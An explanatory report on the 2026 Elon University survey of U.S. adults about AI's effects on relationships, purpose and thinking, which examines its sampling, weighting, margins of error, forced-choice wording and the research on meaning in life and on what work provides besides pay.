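# The 2026 Elon University Survey on AI and Human Purpose

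## The survey and the people it represents

The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University, a private university in North Carolina, polls the public about digital technology and collects forecasts from experts. On September 14, 2026, it published *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie & Anderson, 2026), a national survey about artificial intelligence (AI) and human life by Lee Rainie, the Center's director, and Janna Anderson, its senior researcher. They surveyed 1,505 U.S. adults on May 14–18, 2026. Some questions were about how AI will affect the relationships, sense of purpose and thinking of people in general. Others were for people who already use large language models (LLMs) and were about their own experience. An LLM is an AI system, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers in ordinary language. A chatbot is the product built on it.

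In April 2026 the Center released a study of expert opinion, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*. The vast majority of the experts called on leaders to start building institutions that would help people cope with AI. "Resilience" in the study means the capacity of people and institutions to adapt to AI while keeping their agency, the ability to form their own judgments and act on them. In the survey that followed in May, the public answered questions about some of the experts' worries.

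In the survey, 69% of adults said that AI will weaken bonds between people, 64% chose a statement that it will undermine purpose over an opposite statement, and 55% were not confident that people will keep their ability to think critically. AI users were more positive about their own experience. Among them, 52% said that AI had improved their motivation to learn new skills, while 5% said it had worsened it. But 51% said they had at least sometimes felt lazy or taken easy shortcuts.

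### All adults, and the users among them

The results on fears cover all 1,505 adults surveyed, while those on benefits and regrets cover only the 1,163 who use LLMs. The source line at the foot of the report's pages reads "survey of U.S. adult LLM users" even under results for the whole public. That description is wrong for the 69%, which the report's text gives as a share of U.S. adults, and 342 of the respondents do not use LLMs.

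| Finding | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| AI will weaken human bonds a lot or somewhat | 69% | All adults |
| Used an LLM in the past week | 65% | All adults |
| AI heavily influences my daily routine, or will within five years | 63% | All adults |
| Technology companies could be extremely or very effective in helping people adapt | 39% | All adults |
| AI models are smarter than I am | 56% | LLM users |
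| AI use improved my motivation to learn new skills | 52% | LLM users |
| I felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time | 51% | LLM users |
| I have built my own custom AI agent | 20% | LLM users |

The questions about confidence in other people, including the one on critical thinking, have no such label. Their results almost certainly come from all adults, since the questions are about people in general and the report lists the results among the main findings of a poll of U.S. adults.

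Multiplying a share of users by 0.65 gives the share of all adults. The 52% whose motivation improved and the 51% who felt lazy are majorities of users, but about 34% and 33% of adults.

The fearful and the satisfied overlap, and the published numbers give a minimum for that overlap. The survey found that 69% of adults expect AI to weaken human relationships, while 35% of adults don't use it. Even if all the non-users expected this, the remaining 34 points would have to come from the 65% who are users. So at least half of users expect these systems to weaken human relationships, which means the fear isn't limited to people without experience of chatbots.

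A few of the published figures are inconsistent. Rainie and Anderson write that 73% of users think chatbots have better ideas than they do at least a small amount of the time, but the three component shares (8%, 31% and 30%) add up to 69%, a gap too wide for rounding. The report gives 34% for users whom an LLM helped through a career change, while its web page, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), gives 31%. The web page also opens by saying that nearly two-thirds of adults expect AI to seriously diminish purpose, agency and thinking, but only the question about purpose produced a figure of that size. These discrepancies don't change the main results, but they are a reason to rely on the individual questions rather than the summary sentences.

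### How a panel stands in for a country

SSRS, a survey research firm, very probably did the interviewing. Its report *AI Usage in America* (2026) describes a survey of about 1,000 adults on the same five days in May, with the same 65% figure for past-week use and the same seven chatbots named. SSRS also ran the Center's surveys of January and July 2025. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because the Center didn't always use the same firm. YouGov did the fieldwork for *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), a survey that began on May 18.

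The choice of firm matters because SSRS recruits its respondents at random, while YouGov relies mainly on people who sign up. It also affects how much evidence the two 65% figures provide. SSRS's survey ran on an omnibus, a regular poll in which several clients buy space for their questions. If the Center's questions were part of the same omnibus, the two figures are one measurement published twice rather than separate polls that agree.

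*Methodology and topline findings* (2025), the Center's report on its July 2025 survey of 1,005 adults, describes SSRS's procedure. SSRS keeps a panel of people who have agreed to take surveys. It recruits most of them by drawing home addresses at random from the U.S. Postal Service's delivery file, and some by dialing random prepaid cell phone numbers. For each survey, it draws a new sample from the panel. Most members answer online and a few by telephone (975 and 30 in July 2025), and those who don't respond get up to three email reminders. Everyone who finishes gets a small payment, and members who did not complete high school get a larger one to encourage them to take part.

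Random recruitment matters because it gives nearly every household a known chance of selection, whereas an open website poll is answered by whoever chooses to take it. On a subject like AI, those people may be unusually keen or worried.

Even a random sample comes out lopsided, so SSRS gives each respondent a weight, a number that sets how much that person's answers count. It starts with a base weight:

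base weight = panelist's weight × (N ÷ n)

N is the number of panelists in a stratum (a subgroup of the panel) and n is the number SSRS picked from it. If SSRS picks 100 people from a stratum of 2,000, each of them stands for 20. The next step is raking. Suppose women are 51% of adults but 58% of the sample. Raking multiplies each woman's weight by 51/58 and each man's by 49/42. It then does the same for education, which slightly changes the balance of men and women, so it repeats the adjustments until the sample meets all the targets at once. In July 2025 the targets included age, race, region, religion, party and frequency of internet use. Internet use matters because a panel that answers almost entirely online would otherwise overrepresent heavy internet users, and probably chatbot users.

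Raking can correct only for the variables it uses. If people who join survey panels like new technology more than other people with the same age, education and internet habits, the survey will overestimate the share of LLM users even after weighting.

Rainie and Anderson's sample also included an oversample, which means extra interviews with one group that is later weighted down to its true share of the population. That group was probably LLM users, who make up 1,163 of the 1,505 respondents, or 77%, while the report puts weekly users at 65% of adults. The sample sizes also fit this explanation. The 342 non-users would be 35% of a general sample of about 980 people, close to the 1,000 in SSRS's release, and about 525 additional users would bring the total to 1,505. This assumes that all 1,163 used an LLM in the past week. If the count includes occasional users, a smaller oversample of users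 or an oversample of a different group could explain the gap.

On that assumption, each user counts as about 0.84 of a person and each non-user as about 1.54, which brings users back down to 65% of the weighted total. Surveying extra users makes the Center's estimates about them more precise, especially for small groups such as young adult users, 36% of whom have built a custom AI agent (a version of the software set up to carry out tasks for its owner).

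### How much chance there is in a percentage

Another sample drawn in the same way would have given slightly different numbers. The margin of error states how different, usually at 95% confidence: in 95 of 100 such samples, the result would fall within the margin of the true value. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. The product p × (1 − p) is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. Pollsters use that value to get a single cautious margin for a whole survey.

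Weighting widens the margin, because a sample in which some people count double carries less information than one in which everybody counts the same. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance, so the margin grows by its square root. The Center's survey of January 21–23, 2025 shows the calculation at work. For *Close encounters of the AI kind*, SSRS interviewed 500 LLM users, and the design effect was 1.37:

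1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 500) × √1.37 = 0.051, or 5.1 percentage points

Without the design effect, the margin of error would have been 4.4 points. The 500 weighted interviews gave estimates about as precise as 365 unweighted interviews would have.

The same calculation gives a rough margin of error for the 2026 results. For all 1,505 adults, it is 2.5 points before weighting and about 3 with a design effect like that of January 2025. For the 1,163 users, it is about 3.4. The majorities of 69% and 64% are therefore too large to be explained by chance in sampling. Smaller subgroups have larger margins, and a result for 200 young users would have a margin of about 8 points. The formula covers only chance in who was sampled. It leaves out errors from other sources, such as leading questions, which a larger sample would not fix.

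Comparing two surveys takes one more step, since both carry chance error. The margin for the difference between them is

margin of the difference = √(margin₁² + margin₂²)

and a change smaller than this could easily be noise. Take the share of users who think that AI models are smarter than they are. It was 49% in January 2025 and 56% in May 2026. The two margins, 5.1 and about 3.4, combine to 6.1, so a rise of 7 points only just clears the bar. There is a further difficulty with that comparison. In 2025 the users were people who ever used an LLM, while the 2026 report counts use by the week. People who use these systems every week probably think better of them than people who tried one once, and this alone could produce a rise of a few points with nobody changing their mind.

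### Did use grow from 52% to 65%?

The same change of definition affects the report's most concrete claim, that LLM use grew from 52% of adults in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026.

The reported rise of 13 points is too large to be due to chance. The 52% came from the 939 panelists whom SSRS screened to find its 500 users, and the Center gave that figure a margin of error of 3.2 points. This is what the formula gives with no design effect; with a design effect of 1.37, the margin would be 3.7 points. Even then, the margin of error for the difference would be under 5 points.

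The trouble is that the surveys measured different things. In January 2025 the question was whether people "ever use" LLMs, and they answered as follows:

| Use of LLMs, January 2025 | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Almost constantly | 5% |
| Several times a day | 7% |
| About once a day | 5% |
| Several times a week | 10% |
| Less often | 25% |
| Not at all | 47% |

Nearly half of the 52% were therefore people who used an LLM less than several times a week. The Center's main report on that survey, *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), described the 52% as adults who say they have used LLMs. The 2026 figure of 65% is a stricter measure because it excludes anyone who last opened ChatGPT a month before the interview.

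If the January 2025 survey had asked about use in the past week, nearly all of the 27% who used an LLM several times a week or more would have said yes. Some of the 25% who answered "less often" would have too, since that group includes people who use one once a week. The true figure was therefore between 27% and 52%, which means that weekly use rose by at least 13 points and perhaps by as much as 38. If half of the "less often" group had used an LLM that week, the rise would be about 25 points. The report's comparison is therefore faulty, and it probably understates the growth.

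The change in how the survey asked about use, however, may have raised the 2026 figure. The 2025 question opened with the term "large language models" and gave examples. The 2026 report gives a separate past-week figure for each of seven products, and the 65% looks like the share of people who had used at least one of them. A list of products helps people remember what they have used. It may also count people who would never say that they use a language model but who tap the Meta AI button in an app they open every day. It is hard to say how many such people there are, but they could account for some of the 13-point difference.

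A comparison with another poll suggests that wording does matter. Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organization in Washington, surveyed 5,119 adults on February 17–23, 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 points, and found that about half of adults use chatbots. That is about 15 points below Elon's figure, although Pew's question about use in general should have produced a higher number than Elon's question about the past week. The combined margin of error is under 4 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Three months of growth might explain part of it. The rest probably comes from what each question led people to count as using a chatbot, and perhaps from differences between the two panels. The evidence suggests that between half and two-thirds of adults used chatbots in spring 2026, with Elon's figure at the top of that range.

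The past-week measure also shows little about how often people use AI. Sanchez (2026), in *Survey*, a news item for the trade publication Inside Higher Ed, described the 65% as people who "regularly use AI", and Elon University (2026), in its own announcement, wrote of satisfied "daily users". The measure supports neither phrase, because it counts a person who asked Gemini one question that week the same as a programmer who works with Claude all day. In January 2025, when the Center did ask about frequency, 17% of adults used an LLM about once a day or more. That share has surely grown since, but the 65% doesn't show by how much. The Center's next survey report, *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), published on October 13, again separates out adults who had used an LLM in the previous week.

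ChatGPT and Google's Gemini account for most of the use. In the week before the May 2026 survey, 43% of adults had used ChatGPT and 38% Gemini, compared with 19% for Microsoft's Copilot, 13% for Meta AI, 9% for Anthropic's Claude, 7% for Grok and 3% for DeepSeek. These shares add up to far more than the 65% of adults who had used a chatbot because many people use several. About 24% of adults had used just one, 22% had used two and 19% had used three or more. Gemini has gained the most. In January 2025, half of all LLM users, or about 26% of adults, said they used it at all, well below the 38% who had used it in the past week in 2026. By the same comparison, ChatGPT rose modestly, from about 37% to 43%.

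Rainie and Anderson report that use grew in every demographic group, and the web page lists adults under 30, Black and Hispanic Americans, parents of minor children and workers as the groups where use was highest. In early 2025 the Center had already found higher use among Hispanic and Black adults than among White adults, and 62% use among full-time workers, with small differences by income and education. By May 2026, 49% of adults without a job were weekly users, nearly the share of all adults who had reported any use in January 2025.

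## What the question about purpose measured

The survey's title comes from a single question. Rainie and Anderson asked respondents to choose between two opposing statements about AI and "purpose and meaning in life," and 64% chose the pessimistic one. Neither statement defines purpose or meaning, so respondents had to rely on their own ideas of both.

### Meaning in life and its parts

Psychologists in this field study meaning *in* life and leave the meaning *of* life to philosophers and theologians. *The Science of Meaning in Life* (King and Hicks, 2021) treats meaning in life as an experience that people have to varying degrees and can report on. Most researchers now divide this experience into coherence, purpose and significance. *The three meanings of meaning in life* (Martela and Steger, 2016) defines coherence as the sense that one's life is comprehensible, purpose as a sense of core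 goals, aims and direction, and significance as the sense that one's life has inherent value and is worth living.

A person can have one of these without another. A widower may understand his life and be glad of it but have no goal to work toward. A young lawyer may work every day toward a partnership while doubting that it is worth having.

People can tell the dimensions of meaning apart. In Martela and Steger's *The role of significance relative to the other dimensions of meaning* (2023), 301 Americans rated themselves on 52 statements, and the ratings sorted into the three groups that the theory predicts. In a later experiment, 241 people read sketches of fictional lives, each written to emphasize one of the dimensions, and could tell which was which. In real lives, though, the dimensions tend to go together. Earlier studies had found correlations between coherence and purpose of roughly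 0.5 to 0.7, on a scale where 1 means that two things rise and fall exactly together. So a pollster has some reason to put "purpose and meaning" in one phrase. But AI could affect one without the other. For example, a translator whose work disappears may lose her main aim and still think her life makes sense and matters.

Martela and Steger also separate significance, a life's value to the person living it, from mattering, its value to the wider world. In *Meaning Is About Mattering*, Costin and Vignoles (2020) argue that researchers have neglected mattering in favor of purpose and coherence. Someone who fears being unnecessary because a machine does their job better is worried about mattering at least as much as about having aims. That person would probably choose the pessimistic statement, and the survey would report that answer as a finding about purpose.

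Researchers have also often left the words undefined. The most widely used scale includes the item "I have discovered a satisfying life purpose", with no explanation of what a purpose is. King and Hicks consider this a real flaw but note that the answers still predict health and survival, "whatever people mean by that." People presumably know how their own lives feel even if they can't define the term.

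Rainie and Anderson instead asked about "our" sense of purpose in the future, so the answers are predictions about people in general. Respondents could have a strong sense of purpose and still choose the pessimistic statement. Most of them probably do feel some purpose. King and Hicks cite a large U.S. survey in which nearly 60% of people gave "My life has a clear sense of purpose" one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale, and a Gallup poll in 132 countries in which an average of 91% said that their lives had a special purpose or meaning.

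### Motivation, identity and dignity

The Center's surveys often combine purpose with other subjects in a single item. One item from July 2025 covered "self-identity, meaning, and purpose in life", one from May 2026 covered people's "motivation and purpose", and one in the October 2026 report on work covered "purpose and dignity". Pollsters call such items double-barreled because they cover two or more subjects but allow only one answer.

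Motivation is the concept closest to purpose and the easiest to confuse with it. The article *Meaning in life* defines purpose as "long-term life aspirations that motivate behavior". By this definition, purpose produces motivation, but so do other things, such as a deadline or a wage. A student who lets a chatbot write her essays may have lost the motivation to write while still aiming to become a doctor.

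Identity is a person's idea of who they are. It is closer to coherence, because it depends on fitting past and present into one story. A retired nurse can still think of herself as a nurse long after she has stopped pursuing the aims of the job. Dignity is a person's worth and standing, including in the eyes of others, and is closer to significance and mattering. An employer can damage it by humiliating someone without changing that person's goals.

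When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked about some of these subjects separately, the answers were close but different. Among workers, 70% said that paid work is extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, and 64% said it is that important to their personal identity. The answers are close enough that a question combining the subjects probably measures general worry reasonably well, but it can't show which of them people are worried about.

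### Two statements with two forecasts

The pessimistic statement begins "By replacing human beings in most tasks" and ends with the prediction that AI "will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life". The optimistic one, which 36% chose, begins "By freeing human beings from most routine tasks" and ends with the prediction that AI "will allow us to find greater purpose and meaning in life".

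Each statement combines a forecast about tasks with a claim about how that change will affect people's sense of meaning. AI takes over most tasks in one forecast but only most *routine* tasks in the other, which is a much smaller change. Both statements would be false if AI had no effect on anyone's sense of purpose, and the question did not offer that view as an option.

Several quite ordinary opinions fit neither statement:

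| What a person expects | Fit with the pessimistic statement | Fit with the optimistic statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over few tasks of any kind | Wrong about tasks | Wrong about tasks |
| AI takes over most tasks, with no effect on meaning | Right about tasks, wrong about meaning | Right about routine tasks, wrong about meaning |
| AI takes over routine tasks only, and people lose purpose | Wrong about tasks, right about meaning | Right about tasks, wrong about meaning |
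| Some people gain purpose and others lose it | Partly right about meaning | Partly right about meaning |

Someone who thinks AI is overhyped and will replace very little might read the statements as hypothetical, decide that mass replacement would be bad for people, and choose the pessimistic one. Or she might answer based on her general feeling about the technology. If she chooses the pessimistic statement, the Center counts her among the 64% who expect AI to undermine purpose, even though she doesn't expect it to.

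A respondent might expect AI to do most of today's work but think that people get their meaning from family and religion. He would disagree with what both statements say about meaning. Depending on which half of the sentence he focuses on, he could choose the pessimistic one because "most tasks" matches his forecast, or the optimistic one because it describes no harm.

King and Hicks report research in which people experienced more meaning during their daily routines than at other times, so the person in the third row may be less unusual than they seem. Someone who finds meaning in routine could expect a loss from the same change that the optimistic statement describes as liberating.

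A little arithmetic shows how far an answer can be from a belief. The probability that one of these statements comes true is roughly

P(statement) = P(forecast about tasks) × P(effect on meaning, if the forecast is right)

Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will replace people in most tasks, and an 80% chance that purpose will suffer if it does. He then gives the pessimistic statement a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. He also thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will free people from most routine tasks, but only a 30% chance that this will lead to greater purpose, so he gives the optimistic statement a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. He chooses the pessimistic statement because it is slightly more probable, even though he thinks it is about three times as likely to be false as true.

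The mismatch could have pushed the result in either direction. If AI did most tasks, it would almost certainly be doing most routine ones, so the optimistic forecast is the safer prediction and should have attracted respondents who thought hard about tasks. But losing most tasks threatens purpose more than losing the dull ones, which makes the pessimistic conclusion easier to accept. "Replacing" also suggests a loss and "freeing" a gain, so a respondent could choose between the forecasts without thinking about purpose.

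A cleaner question would have respondents assume that AI came to do most tasks, then choose whether people would have more purpose, less, or about the same. The Center's October report included a question a little closer to this, and 65% of adults agreed that people will lose purpose and dignity if AI takes some of the meaning out of work. But that condition already includes a loss of meaning, which makes it easy to agree, and people can agree without expecting work to become less meaningful. Neither question measured whether people would in fact lose purpose if AI took over their tasks.

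### Answers when people could take a middle position

Rainie and Anderson also asked a softer survey question on nearly the same subject, namely how confident people were that others will keep their sense of motivation and purpose as AI advances. Of the respondents, 46% were not confident, 15% were confident, and the remaining 39% or so fell in between or gave no answer.

The meaning of the middle group's answer depends on its label. On the survey's questions about institutions, the answer below "extremely" and "very" effective was "somewhat" effective. If the confidence scale worked the same way, the 39% were mostly people who felt somewhat confident, and the survey that produced the 64% figure also found that a slim majority of Americans (15% plus 39%) had at least some confidence that people will keep their purpose.

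The July 2025 survey gave people still more ways to answer without taking a side. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked 1,005 adults how "deepening interactions between people and AIs" would change 12 human capacities and behaviors by 2035. One of the 12 was self-identity, meaning and purpose in life. For that item, 42% expected more negative change than positive, 9% expected more positive than negative, and 25% expected fairly equal amounts of each. Another 10% expected little or no change, and 13% didn't know.

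According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Public fears about the impact of AI systems* (2025), Rainie and Anderson first used the list of 12 traits in a questionnaire for experts, which may be why some items are so abstract. *Poll*, Elon University's news release on the results, notes that members of the public were more likely than the experts to say they didn't know.

Purpose was also among the items on the list that worried Americans least in 2025. For purpose, 42% expected mostly negative change from AI, the same share as for mental well-being. Only curiosity and the capacity to learn (38%) and trust in shared values had lower shares. Social and emotional intelligence had the highest, at 55%.

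Another comparison in the October 2026 report comes from a question about whether AI will make it easier or harder for workers to flourish and live meaningful lives five years from now. People could also answer that it would do both equally.

| Subject of the question | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two statements on purpose and meaning (May 2026) | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Confidence that people will keep motivation and purpose (May 2026) | 46% | 15% | 39% |
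| Change in identity, meaning and purpose by 2035 (July 2025) | 42% | 9% | 48% |
| Workers flourishing and living meaningful lives (October 2026 report) | 34% | 26% | 40% |

When people could decline to take a side, 39% to 48% did. The polling firm Verasight got a similar result on a more personal question. Its *Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI* (2026) asked 1,000 Americans whether a sense of purpose they had clarified with AI's help would still feel like their own. About 45% thought it wouldn't, 22% thought it would, and 33% chose the neutral answer.

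### What happens to the undecided

A forced-choice question makes people pick a statement, with no middle answer. Pessimism was higher on this question than on the May 2026 confidence question (64% against 46%), but optimism rose by more, from 15% to 36%. If everyone who lacked confidence chose the pessimistic statement and everyone who was confident chose the optimistic one, the 39% in the middle split almost evenly, with 18 points going to the pessimistic statement and 21 to the optimistic one. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by about three to one on the confidence question, but by less than two to one on the forced choice.

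Polls on AI in general show the same pattern. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five U.S. surveys that used random samples. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In a Quinnipiac University poll that March, 55% expected AI to do more harm and 34% more good. The negative share was almost the same in both polls, but the positive share was nearly four times as high in Quinnipiac's. Much of that difference probably comes from people who choose a middle answer when there is one and lean toward mild optimism when there isn't.

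Neither comparison isolates the effect of a middle answer. Pew's question was about feelings and Quinnipiac's about consequences, and Quinnipiac interviewed by telephone while Pew used an online panel. In the Center's case, the questions also cover different subjects, since a person can doubt that others will stay motivated without expecting AI to undermine meaning. To isolate the effect, a pollster would randomly assign respondents to two versions of one question, identical except for the middle answer.

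However the undecided split, at most 46% of adults lacked confidence in people keeping their motivation and purpose, while 64% chose the pessimistic statement. So at least 18% of adults, more than a quarter of those who chose the statement, did so without having said they lacked that confidence. The true figure could be much higher. The same people answered both questions, so cross-tabulating their answers would give it exactly.

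The softer questions suggest that about two-fifths of adults are firmly pessimistic about purpose, and that roughly 20 points of the 64% come from people who lean that way when they have to choose. Even two-fifths may be too high, because being "not confident" that people will keep their purpose is weaker than expecting them to lose it, and only 34% expected AI to make it harder for workers to live meaningful lives. The two statements also didn't measure how strong respondents' pessimism was. When asked how much they expected human bonds to weaken, 69% expected some weakening, but only 33% said "a lot". Still, among all adults, pessimists outnumber optimists on every one of the Center's questions, regardless of wording.

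### Why 42% and 64% are not a trend

The Center's figure was 22 points higher in May 2026 than in July 2025. The surveys had margins of error of 3.5 points and about 3 points, so the margin for the difference is under 5 points and chance can't explain the increase. The two surveys asked different questions, which can explain it.

People could choose from five answers in 2025 but only two in 2026. The 2025 question also covered identity and set a date of 2035, while the 2026 statements had no date. The supposed cause changed too, from people's growing interactions with AI to AI taking over their tasks. In ten months, the share who were hopeful about AI and purpose rose from 9% to 36%, and the share who were fearful grew by half. It is much more plausible that undecided people had to pick one of the two answers than that hope and fear both grew this much.

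Measuring a trend requires asking the same question more than once. Pew has done this for AI in general, with slight changes to its introductory wording but the same answer options. Roser reports that in 2021 about two Americans were more concerned than excited for each one who was more excited than concerned, and that by 2026 the ratio was above five to one. Worry about purpose may well have grown along with this general concern, but to find out, the Center would have to repeat either its 2025 item or its 2026 statements word for word.

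## Whether losing tasks would mean losing purpose

The pessimistic statement that 64% of adults chose is a short argument with some steps missing, since it doesn't say why losing tasks would mean losing purpose. Spelled out, the replacement argument goes like this:

1. AI will replace people in most tasks.
2. Those tasks supply much of people's purpose.
3. Nothing else would supply enough purpose to make up for them.
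4. So people's sense of purpose will decline.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the size of the decline depends on two quantities. Let s be the share of a person's purpose that comes from the tasks AI takes over, and r the fraction of that loss she makes up from other sources. Then

purpose remaining = 1 − s × (1 − r)

Someone who gets 40% of her purpose from such tasks and makes up three quarters of the loss keeps 90% of her purpose. If she makes up none of it, she keeps 60%. Nobody can measure purpose this precisely, but the formula shows why a person could expect AI to take over most work, think work matters a great deal, and still expect little harm.

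### Tasks, jobs and forecasts

A job is a bundle of tasks, and AI can take over many of them without eliminating the job. A simple model of one firm shows what the outcome depends on:

workers needed = workers now × (1 − share of work automated) × growth in output

Suppose a firm has ten bookkeepers and AI takes over 60% of their work. If the amount of bookkeeping stays the same, the firm needs only four of them. If cheaper bookkeeping attracts two and a half times as much business, it still needs all ten. So AI could do most of today's tasks while most people still had jobs, and the effect on their purpose would depend on which tasks they had left.

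*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closest to an expert forecast of the first premise. The institute regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

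The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the panel does agree, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

These dates may be too late. The panel also forecast how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR estimated this limit at 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

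But AGI by this definition could exist without replacing many people. A system that cost five times as much as a human worker would qualify, and few employers would buy it to do that worker's job. The definition also leaves out physical tasks, which are most of what a roofer does and much of what a nurse does. And it covers only paid occupations, while the Elon survey's statement was about tasks in general, which include raising children and caring for a sick parent.

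AI currently does far less than this. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 U.S. adults in the summer of 2026, found that 55% of workers don't use AI regularly. A third use it at least monthly and say it saves them an hour or more a week. Only 9% of workers report saving eight hours or more, a fifth of a 40-hour week, and they account for more than half of all the hours saved.

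Few people seem to have lost a job to AI so far. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a figure of about 3% of workers, from a national poll of 1,250 employed adults. In the same poll, 6% had moved into roles that AI created between 2023 and 2026, and 9% had received promotions linked to AI. The 3% is probably too low, because the poll left out anyone who lost a job to AI and hasn't found another.

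The public expects much more disruption. In the Center's October 2026 survey on work, 83% of adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. The Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years in a June survey, up from 64% in 2024. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 14% chose. Without them, Pew's figure would also be about 83%, so the polls may not disagree.

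Expecting fewer jobs is a much weaker belief than the first premise. If AI eliminated one job in twenty and created none, the 83% would be right, but 95% of jobs would remain. Workers are also less worried about their own jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% worry technology could make their job obsolete, although that share was up seven points in a year.

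So the first premise is far from true of work in 2026, but there is a serious possibility that it will become true within the working lives of today's young people.

### What work provides besides pay

The best-known account of what people lose along with a job comes from the social psychologist Marie Jahoda. In the early 1930s she studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only large employer, a textile factory, had closed. She and her colleagues called the villagers' new free time a "tragic gift" because their days became chaotic and they wasted most of their time.

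Jahoda later developed a theory from this and other studies of unemployment. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, explain that she called earning money the manifest function of employment, meaning the one people intend. She also identified five latent functions, which people get without setting out to:

- **Time structure:** work gives the day and week a fixed rhythm, which people find hard to create for themselves.
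- **Social contact:** almost any job brings regular contact with people outside the family.
- **Collective purpose:** workers feel useful to others and part of something larger than themselves.
- **Status:** other people respect someone who has a job and earns their own money.
- **Activity:** work sets goals from outside, without which, Jahoda thought, people tend to be idle.

Jahoda's "collective purpose" is closer to mattering than to the purpose in the survey question, despite the similar name. The aims that Martela and Steger call purpose are closer to what she called activity. Someone who loses a job can therefore lose both a sense of mattering and a set of aims, and may find one easier to replace than the other.

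Jahoda believed that hobbies and volunteering could provide some of these benefits but usually couldn't fully replace a job. Paul and his colleagues tested the theory by pooling the results of earlier studies. Employed people had more of all five latent functions than unemployed people, and each function predicted mental health even when the others were held constant. Together with income, the five explained 19% of the variation in mental health. That is a lot for a single theory, but most of the variation comes from other causes, such as physical health and temperament, and from measurement error.

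A rival theory, the agency restriction model, holds that unemployment hurts mainly because people without money can't plan or do much. Aitken, Cannon and colleagues (2023) tested both theories in *The Benefits of Work*, using data on 69,723 people from 90 sources, and found support for each. The lost benefits, apart from activity, statistically accounted for the whole difference in distress between employed and unemployed people. Only collective purpose, status and financial strain helped explain the difference in life satisfaction, and they explained only part of it. Money had an especially strong link to life satisfaction. So a guaranteed income would probably prevent much of the harm from losing a job, but not all of it.

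Comparisons like these can exaggerate the harm, because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs. Factory closures are a better test, since everyone loses their job regardless of their mental health. *Jahodas Modell der latenten Deprivation*, a set of German slides on the theory, gives an average effect on well-being of 0.38 standard deviations in studies of factory closures and 0.52 in other studies. The effect in factory closures is still roughly three quarters as large, which is good evidence that losing a job makes people feel worse.

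But some of that harm comes from being unemployed in a society where most adults are expected to work. *The need for work*, a study of 998 people representative of the German population, found that employees had more time structure, social contact, collective purpose and activity than students, homemakers and retirees. Even unskilled manual workers had more of these than people without jobs. But employees did not have significantly higher status than those three groups, who are not expected to have jobs.

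Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb's *Changing Identity* (2014) used a long-running German survey and found that unemployed people's life satisfaction rose substantially when they reached retirement, although they had no job before or after. The main change was that they were no longer expected to work. If AI put most people out of work, the unhappiness of not meeting that expectation might largely disappear, so today's unemployed are an imperfect guide to how people would feel.

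In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) point out that most research compares whole occupations, even though people find some tasks in a job more meaningful than others. A teacher may love explaining fractions and hate filling in attendance forms. If AI took over only the forms, she would have fewer tasks but would probably find more purpose in her job.

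That is roughly the outcome described in the Elon survey's optimistic statement, but AI may not take the dull tasks first. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* that tasks workers associate with happiness or a sense of agency may be disproportionately exposed to AI. A copywriter could end up checking a machine's drafts all day instead of writing. She would keep her job and salary but could lose much of what she liked about the work, and unemployment figures would not reflect that loss.

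### How much workers would give up to keep working

In *What is Work For?* (2026), Julian Jacobs, a researcher at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, asked 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and India what their jobs were worth to them. The research organization More in Common conducted the survey with support from Google DeepMind.

Jacobs sorted workers into four groups by their main motive:

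| Main motive for working | What workers value | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% |
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% |
| Community | Belonging and socializing | 23% |
| Status | Recognition and prestige | 17% |

Nearly three quarters of workers thus had a main motive other than money, and 81% of respondents were satisfied with their jobs. Motives varied little with income or between white-collar and blue-collar workers, so professionals are not the only ones who care about the work itself. The intrinsic group, which comes closest to the second premise, makes up only a third of workers.

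He then asked what guaranteed income would persuade people to leave their jobs, with options rising in steps of 10 percentage points up to 120% of their current salary. Most would leave for an income equal to their salary. But 20% would stay even if offered 120%, and the share was similar among low earners (21%) and high earners (22%).

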